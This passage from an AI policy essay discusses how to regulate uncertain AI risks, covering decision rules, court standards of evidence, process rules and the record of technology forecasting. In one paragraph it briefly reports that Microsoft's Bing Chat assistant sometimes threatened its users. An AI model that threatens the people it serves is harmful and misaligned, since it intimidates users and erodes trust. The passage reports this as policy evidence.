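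How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, ignoring future generations. A testing rule that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. The median AI expert and the median forecaster in the tournament should both support it. A halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and halves the risk is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1.25%, so the median AI expert should support it and the median forecaster should oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against very expensive rules.

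Some of the disagreement may be about how much people think they know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the extent of their ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Both groups could agree that the evidence for a catastrophe has a strength of 0.0005. The sceptics would then put the evidence against it at 0.4995 and their ignorance at 0.5, while the worried group would put the evidence against it at 0.0015 and their ignorance at 0.998.

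Nobody has asked the two groups for these numbers, so this is only a possible explanation. The method's results also depend heavily on how opinions are combined. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% sure that a catastrophe will happen and 85% sure that it won't, while another is 20% sure that it will and 80% sure that it won't. One standard way of combining their views makes a catastrophe 4% plausible, and another makes it 32%.

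### Precaution, worst cases and regret

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein believes such situations are real but rare. More often, regulators know that a probability or a benefit lies within some range, and that can be enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein would adopt it without asking where in that range the benefits fall (*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, 2024).

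When the range is too wide for that, people often turn to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Few people object to this, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much to spend or which harms to tackle first. The strong form bars anyone from going ahead with a risky activity until they have shown it to be safe. Sunstein argues in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A developer couldn't release a model that might help criminals, and a regulator couldn't block it either, because it might also help doctors find a cure.

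Maximin is a more precise rule that selects the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose an AI disaster would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and a regulation that costs 30 would cut that loss to 60. Maximin favors the regulation, because its worst case is a total loss of 90 instead of 100.

| | Loss without a disaster | Loss in a disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | 30 | 90 | 30 |
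| Don't adopt it | 0 | 100 | 10 |

A legislature that follows maximin adopts the rule, because a loss of 90 is better than a loss of 100. It would adopt the rule even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

Minimax regret leads to the opposite decision. Regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best the legislature could have achieved had it known the future. If it adopts the rule and no disaster comes, it regrets the 30 it spent. If it does nothing and the disaster comes, it regrets only 10, since the rule would have cost 30 to save 40. It therefore rejects the rule to keep its largest possible regret as small as it can. On expected value, the rule is worth adopting only if 30 + 60p is less than 100p, where p is the probability of disaster, so p must be more than 75%.

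Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities, but when there are only two outcomes, each leads to the same choices as assuming a particular probability. A legislature that follows maximin adopts any rule that would save more in a disaster than it costs, as it would if it were certain of the disaster. Under minimax regret, the rule has to save more than twice its cost in a disaster, which is the right test for someone who thinks a disaster is 50% likely. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal, and minimax regret in effect does so here.

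The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose someone proposes a second rule that costs 50 and would prevent the disaster entirely. The best possible result in a disaster is now a loss of 50, so the largest regret is 50 for doing nothing, 50 for the new rule and 40 for the original rule. The legislature now adopts the original rule, which it rejected before, only because someone proposed another one, and lobbyists could exploit this.

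The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the bad outcome. Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be credible. Sunstein's conditions are similar. The worst case should be much worse under one option than under the other, the possible gains should be about the same, and avoiding the worst case shouldn't cost too much. The rule in the table doesn't meet Sunstein's conditions because it costs 30 and makes the worst case only 10 better.

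Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. This is more convincing for SB 1047, which Tokson supported, than for a ban on advanced AI, which would also give up benefits that Sunstein expects to be extraordinary. Sunstein adds that a society facing a thousand uncertain catastrophes could spend all its money on the first and have nothing left for dangers it knows are likely. He also says that earlier writers' use of maximin for nuclear power and genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date. Even so, he thinks strong measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise.

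Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed another approach, robust decision making. They test a proposed policy under many assumptions, look for those under which it does badly, and revise the policy to cover them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit many estimates of the risk has the same aim. Suppose a security standard costs 2, saves 3 by preventing ordinary cybercrime, and cuts the loss from an AI disaster from 100 to 95. It is better than nothing however likely a disaster is. But if a disaster is 20% likely, the standard only reduces the expected net loss from 20 to 18. A policy can be useful at any level of risk and still be far too weak if the risk is high, which was Englander's concern. Legislators can use robust decision making to learn which assumptions would make a policy fail, but they still have to judge whether those assumptions are likely enough to matter.

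### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

According to Sunstein's article *Maximin* (2020), the rule is also attractive when very bad outcomes may be more probable than usual. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, because the probabilities shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse. People have very little experience of rare extremes, and the economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this ignorance fattens the tail. Under standard assumptions about how much people dislike poverty, the expected loss is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. An analyst can make the loss finite by capping the worst outcome, but its size then depends on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it.

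The economist William Nordhaus shows in a simplified version when this happens. Let γ again be people's aversion to risk, and let the probability density of a very low level of consumption c be proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − γ > 0

Suppose we divide outcomes below some low level of consumption into ranges, the first from that level down to half of it, the next from a half to a quarter, and so on. If γ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, each range adds half as much to the expected loss as the one above it, so the total is finite. If γ = 3.5 and k = 1, each range adds 41% more than the one above it, so the total grows without limit.

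In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues that these assumptions are too strong. If losing all consumption were infinitely bad, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. The distribution of past economic disasters also doesn't seem fat-tailed enough for the theorem to apply. Nordhaus adds that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, even if they dominate the expected loss.

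Weitzman asked whether his principle would stop all progress if people took it literally, and admitted that he didn't know the full answer. He wanted people to apply it case by case, depending on how much is known about the limits of the damage. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. He worried less about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations, and less about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit Earth. His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change was more serious. By his test, an attack on a payments network can't dominate a cost-benefit analysis, because the damage has a limit, but nobody has found a similar limit for the damage from losing control of very capable AI.

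Critics often compare such arguments to the thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly false. But a few symbols can describe a number far too large to write out in full, so the stranger can increase the number of threatened deaths much faster than the threat becomes less believable. Someone who simply maximises expected value would have to pay.

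Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. But the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* warns that people misapply the label to any case with high stakes. A mugging also requires a tiny probability. The median forecaster's estimate of 0.38%, about 1 in 260, is not tiny, and *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance within a decade would justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply, fairly, that nobody knows whether the probability is 1% or one in a million, but that also means they can't show the argument is a mugging.

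### Vast hopes

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a stranger offers Pascal any finite amount of happiness he likes in return for his money. A company could similarly argue that a licensing rule has a one-in-a-million chance of delaying an AI that would end all disease, and that so large a benefit outweighs any protection the rule could offer. If a legislator lets unlimited losses decide the matter, it is hard to see why unlimited benefits shouldn't count too. The expected value of the rule is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

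Maximax, the opposite of maximin, means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Sunstein would consider it when two options have similar worst cases and one has a much better best case. His example is a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, although the possible loss is small.

If a rule delays a cure, later generations can still have it, but extinction is permanent. This is a reason to give more weight to permanent disasters than to delayed benefits, but it doesn't apply to a rule that stops a technology forever. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. A company that cites vast future benefits to argue for removing an existing protection should have to explain its estimates too, because it is asking other people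 to give up that protection.

### Writing the futures down

All these methods require a list of possible outcomes, and some of the most serious harms from AI may not be on anyone's list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend it. An agency or insurer writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with real-world events, publishes the result and writes the next story. The writers and underwriters work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

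The US government already does something similar with terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an equivalent for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Details like these let officials see where someone could have stopped the attack. They can also reassure people if underwriters find that a frightening scenario depends on a long series of unlikely events.

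But the Atlanta exercise mainly asked insurers to estimate losses, which they can do from property values and medical costs. Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which underwriters would often have to base on the personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The proposal can identify harms that nobody has thought of, describe them and give them a rough price. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty, since no one can know how many harms are still missing.

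The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses scenarios to test policies instead. The group, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The group found this useful when it wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added an urgent programme to develop that technology.

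This test is most useful for the fourth link in an argument from future capabilities, the claim that the rule will change the outcome. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a company has to choose between continuing with a system it may lose control of and letting a Chinese rival overtake it, and the threat of lawsuits hardly affects that choice. The group accepts that liability may work well against other dangers, such as misuse.

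Writing a scenario doesn't establish how likely it is. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Yet extra detail often makes a story more convincing, and the AI Futures Project warns that people can become too confident in a scenario by writing it. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible futures. A policy probably needs more work if it fails in every scenario its supporters can write, and succeeding in one is only a minimum test.

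## How much evidence should a risk that has not happened need?

A scenario can show how a harm might happen, but officials who restrict a product on that basis may have to defend the decision in court. Judges have ruled for decades on how much evidence of a future harm is enough, in disputes over food, chemicals and oil ports, and more recently over copyright. They have had to decide how large a risk must be to justify a rule, for instance whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer is enough, and how strong the evidence must be that the risk is that large.

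### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned the use of four antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Doctors also used these drugs to treat people, and ministers feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), scientists could not establish whether this risk was real or how serious it was.

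The harm also depended on a future change in medicine. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, although its doctors did not yet use the related human drugs. Danish scientists admitted that there was no acute threat, but warned that resistance would matter if doctors came to need those drugs. The EU's expert committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Council banned virginiamycin despite the committee's advice.

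Pfizer sued, and in 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. The judges held that officials don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the same court's judgment that day on another of the four drugs, requires the available scientific data to support the risk adequately. The judges also ruled out "zero risk" as a goal, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm.

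Under this test, elected politicians decide how much risk is too much. They may consider how severe the harm would be, whether people could reverse it and how long it might take to appear. This helped the Council, since the judges considered antibiotic resistance virtually irreversible. The court was stricter about procedure, requiring officials to first obtain as thorough an assessment as possible from independent experts. Officials who disagree with those experts must explain why, with reasoning of the same scientific quality.

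Officials must also assess risks properly when they approve a product. Sweden persuaded the same court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat because the risk assessment was flawed, according to IEEP's *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007).

### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade disputes, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a country choose its own level of health protection but require a risk assessment to support each measure. In 1998 the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled against the ban.

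The Appellate Body held that countries cannot rely on theoretical uncertainty, which always remains because scientists can never be certain that a substance will do no harm. But it did not require a risk to reach any minimum size. A government may also follow a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives are at stake, and may consider risks outside the laboratory, "in the real world where people live and work and die".

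The ban failed because the European Communities' evidence was about a different risk. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but had not examined the traces left in meat. Studies that had examined the traces concluded that the meat was safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The European Communities replied that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors might miss it. The Appellate Body agreed that misuse counts as a risk. But the only systematic study of misuse it was shown offered a theoretical framework and did not investigate what happened on farms or at borders.

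An argument from future AI capabilities can fail in the same way. Evidence that models are getting better at finding software flaws is relevant to the payments network in the earlier example, but it is about as general as the cancer studies. Officials would have a stronger case if they had tested models on copies of the payment software and studied how criminals get access to models. One criticism of the Appellate Body's approach is that it requires evidence this specific even if a country's people would lose very little from a ban.

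### Benzene at work

American law sets a higher bar, at least for workplace chemicals. By the 1970s researchers had shown that high doses of benzene, an ingredient of motor fuel and many solvents, cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had not found that anyone developed leukaemia at 10 parts per million. It was following its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no dose is safe unless someone proves otherwise and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

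In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down the new limit, though no single opinion had a majority. Four justices held that OSHA must first find that workers face a "significant" risk under the existing limit. Three of them added that OSHA must show that such a risk more likely than not exists. They thought a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well want to act if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could err on the side of safety if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

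OSHA lost because it failed to make a required finding, though the evidence might have been good enough. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For someone who worked under those conditions for 45 years, that is a risk of up to 1 in 2,000, half the risk in the justices' petrol example and 500,000 times the risk in their chlorinated water example. OSHA rejected the estimate and argued that nobody could calculate the benefits of a lower limit precisely. The justices said they had no opinion on what findings the evidence might have supported. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. H2O, a publisher of open law casebooks, notes that OSHA's later rules all tried to comply with the 1980 opinion.

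Four justices dissented in the Benzene Case, formally *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. The demand for numbers also suits some risks better than others. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) gives the economic effects of climate change as an example of something hard to quantify. The probability of losing control of very capable AI is even harder to quantify.

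The benzene test is ambiguous when the danger does not exist yet. Suppose an agency adopts the payments rule and defends it in court with the earlier example's forecast of a 50% chance that a developer builds the capability and a 5% chance of a shutdown. The agency's lawyers could argue that the risk is significant because 5% is far above 1 in 1,000. The AI companies' lawyers could answer that there is no risk unless somebody builds the capability, and that a 50% chance of that is not "more likely than not".

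The agency's argument fits the purpose of the rule better. The payments rule is worth its cost even if the capability is only 30% likely, but a judge who accepted the companies' argument would strike it down. However, the agency's argument lets officials justify a rule on weak evidence if the possible harm is large enough, so judges would also have to examine the basis for the 30% estimate.

### Worst cases in environmental reviews

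Courts and officials have also argued about which unlikely disasters a government must examine. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules requiring agencies that could not obtain or afford important information to write a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers should have analysed the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo before it approved an oil port at Galveston, Texas.

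The US Council on Environmental Quality came to think that requiring agencies to analyse the worst case encouraged endless speculation, because anyone can imagine something worse than the worst case in a report. In 1986 it replaced that requirement with a rule that agencies say what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in a case about a ski resort in Washington State.

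The 1986 rule excluded scenarios with no evidence behind them but kept those that were merely unlikely. An agency had to discuss a dam failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 if engineers could explain how it would happen. This was a modest demand, because the Act only requires agencies to examine a danger before they decide, and they may still approve the project. Officials can reasonably ask for less evidence before they study a risk than before they ban something because of it.

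The rule is no longer in force. In January 2025 President Trump told the Council to propose repealing its regulations under the Act, and the Council removed them all that April. It did so mainly because it concluded that it lacked the authority to issue binding rules, so the repeal was not a judgement on how agencies should treat unlikely catastrophes. The Act still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Each agency, and then the courts, must now decide whether those include very unlikely disasters.

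### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of this problem with AI. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the evidence dilemma. If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt measures that are useless or unnecessary. If they wait, people may suffer serious harm. The 2026 edition explains that models gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. By the time a careful two-year study of a model's effects is finished, most people may have stopped using that model.

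The dilemma affects some risks more than others. The first edition, published in January 2025, reported solid evidence of harm from scams, fake sexual images, biased systems and breaches of privacy, but only partial evidence about mass job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. A government that acted only on solid evidence would have dealt with the first group and ignored the second, however large the possible harms.

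Many people who call for "evidence-based AI policy" worry more about acting too early. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted AI rules to come from "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed new kinds of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado asks for more evidence than the European judges did in the antibiotics case, where nobody yet understood how much resistance the feed additives caused.

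*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will neglect certain risks. One reason for the bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from the failure.

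Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but models trained not to make them still associate some groups with worse qualities in subtler ways. Effects on a whole society are even harder to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on every flight would still survive nine in a row 39% of the time.

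Their most serious charge is that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They present a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047, a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Bommasani's group has since listed such ties in its publications.

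The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one respect, because by 1965 many smokers had already died of lung cancer and the industry was disputing evidence that existed. Nobody has died from a loss of control over AI, so people who ask for evidence of that risk may be asking because they have none. The ozone layer is a closer comparison, because chemists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look. Casper and colleagues also choose cases in which the people who wanted to wait were wrong, whereas Sunstein thinks precaution went too far with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The history shows that a demand for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but each demand still has to be judged on its merits.

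### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do, which they call substantive, from rules about how they do it, which they call process rules. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. For a process rule they think it is a reason to act, because the rule will improve the understanding. They propose 15 measures:

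- **Government institutes** would study AI risks and test systems.
- **Registration and records** would cover the most capable models, their intended uses, the computing power behind them, the developer's security measures and any procedure for shutting the models down.
- **Risk reports** would include the developer's own assessment, an independent one, a plan to reduce the risks, regular monitoring after release and prompt reports of serious incidents.
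- **Outside scrutiny** would come from publishing the records with sensitive parts removed, giving regulators the full versions, letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals, and protecting whistleblowers.
- **Labels** would help people trace AI-generated content.

By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place. The United States and the United Kingdom each had one, a government AI institute.

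Mandatory records would also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that tells firms not to describe dangers in documents, because an opposing lawyer might later find them. A company that follows this advice may know less about its own products than it could. If every developer has to assess its models and courts can compare the results, a careless assessment also becomes a legal risk.

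The payments example shows why weak evidence can justify a process rule even when it cannot justify a substantive one. In the version where the full rule costs $3 billion and is worth adopting only once the capability exists, suppose that nobody outside the companies will find out whether a model has the dangerous ability unless the law requires tests. The tests cost $100 million and have a 50% chance of revealing the ability. If they do, the chance of a shutdown is 10% and the full rule is worth $1 billion after its cost. The tests are therefore worth 0.5 × $1 billion − $0.1 billion = $400 million, assuming the late rule works as well as an early one would. If the delay cut the share of the loss that the rule prevents from 40% to 30%, the rule would be worth nothing and the tests would waste $100 million.

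US Supreme Court justices had suggested something similar in the benzene case. OSHA could set a limit of, say, 5 parts per million and still make employers monitor the air and test workers' health at lower levels. The results would show whether to lower the limit.

Process rules still burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They describe the main downside of a badly drawn threshold as extra paperwork for a few companies, which they call practically negligible compared with the risks. This argument is persuasive for registration but less so for independent testing, which takes skilled staff and time before a release. Critics also object that the records may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should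 not protect itself from information.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

The researchers on the two sides have similar views on the standard of proof. Bommasani and his colleagues want strong evidence before highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. Both groups disagree more sharply with people like Casado, who would wait for evidence before adopting any new kinds of rules.

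The two sides' proposals for producing evidence also overlap. By July 2025 many of the researchers behind the 2024 article wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose their safety practices and test results, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits and account bans. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to compel developers. Bommasani's side would give them incentives to test models before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it.

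In law, the burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge. OSHA's cancer policy put both on industry, and four Supreme Court justices held that Congress had not allowed that. They noted that Congress had allowed it for some other toxic substances. EU pesticide law also requires a company to show that its product is safe before anyone may sell it.

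Casper and colleagues' measures would put only the burden of production on AI developers. Regulators would still have to persuade a court that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, but they would have the developers' test results to work with. This division seems sensible, since the developers have the models and often know most about them. A regulator that bears both burdens can lose because the company withholds its evidence.

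The burden of persuasion matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into copies of payment software, and the model gets halfway into the network before it fails. The model will probably go on sale if the regulator has to persuade a court that it is dangerous, as OSHA did, but probably not if the developer has to show that it is safe, as a pesticide maker does in the EU.

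## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

If tests of a new model are inconclusive, a regulator has to rely on forecasts of what that model, or the next one, will be able to do. People have been forecasting technology for more than a century, and researchers have checked well over a thousand of their predictions. Depending on the study, between 14% and 89% were right. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the researchers chose and scored the predictions.

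### Checking old predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with experience in science and industry to rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as right. Widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

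About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright thinks this is because computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy examined whether they meant this literally. Kahn and Wiener had also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. They must have thought the main 100 were likelier than that, so they apparently expected at least 83 of them to come true, but about 45 did.

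A 2012 study by the engineer Carie Mullins for the US Department of Defense collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found much the same in a smaller sample. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

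Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined predictions made at least ten years ahead in 16 reports on subjects from population to space travel. She counted a prediction as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the stated date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Of the 435 predictions she could check, 152 (35%) were right, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48% of the time, and those based on asking experts 16%. Forecasts of technology were right 37% of the time, and forecasts of the economy 18%.

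The errors of forecasts in that study grew roughly in proportion to how far ahead they looked. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead scored as well as forecasts for 10 years ahead, which seems to contradict the earlier work, but Mullins's rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast could be nine years off and still count as correct.

The most favourable result comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, scored 0.87, while predictions about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. When judged only on whether they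 identified a promising direction for research, 89% of the predictions were right.

The scoring rules in Kott and Perconti's study partly explain why the forecasters they assessed did so much better than those Mullins assessed. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed or a company offered it for sale anywhere in the world, whether or not any army used it. The technology only had to exist by 2020, so they did not penalize forecasts of technologies that had arrived many years earlier. They were strict in one respect, treating cautious statements such as "possible, if research goes well" as flat predictions.

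### Vague wording, missing forecasts and generous marking

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead, and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little about this from past forecasts. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, a panel for the research organisation RAND predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or wider use of ordinary ones. The same panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers, who assessed the prediction, pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942 and assumed that they had misunderstood what the panel meant.

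Even a clear prediction is hard to judge without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence but badly if they claimed 90%. Forecasters can also raise their scores by making easy predictions, so Muehlhauser wants to compare them with a simple baseline, such as extending the previous trend, though few old studies allow this comparison.

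Some predictions never reach researchers. Muehlhauser observes that people tend to cite famous successes if they think long-range forecasting works and famous failures if they don't. Even careful samples have gaps. Mullins could not check 43% of the predictions that were clear enough to assess. Her finding that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late covers only the 236 predictions that eventually came true, so predicted technologies that never arrived don't count as late.

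Kott and Perconti point out that nobody scores forecasters on the technologies they failed to predict. For a legislature, these omissions may be more dangerous than wrong predictions, because nobody will have proposed a rule for a capability that nobody expected.

Forecasters who score their own predictions also tend to report good results. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil rated his own predictions 78% exactly right and 3% wrong. Albright's independent judges gave Kahn and Wiener 45%. The predictions were different, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason to ask who did the scoring. The State of AI Report, an annual survey, has scored 69 of its own predictions since 2018. It publishes its reasons, so readers can dispute them, and gives one score that counts only full successes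 and another that gives half credit for near misses.

Scoring of past forecasts can also be too harsh. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that would make up the stations for communicating with spacecraft in 1985. Mullins scored it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Open Philanthropy, which funded Mullins's study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

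A better method is to fix the date, the test and the judge in advance. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), left the original text unedited. A bet is stricter still, because the loser has a reason to check the result. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee says he made a bet with a friend about autonomous vehicles in 2010 and won it in March 2026.

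### Solar panels and driverless cars

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated solar power for more than a decade. Its *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. The world passed that figure around the start of 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The IEA repeatedly assumed that companies would keep installing about as many panels each year as they already did. But annual installations kept growing, and each doubling of total capacity cut the price of panels by about a fifth.

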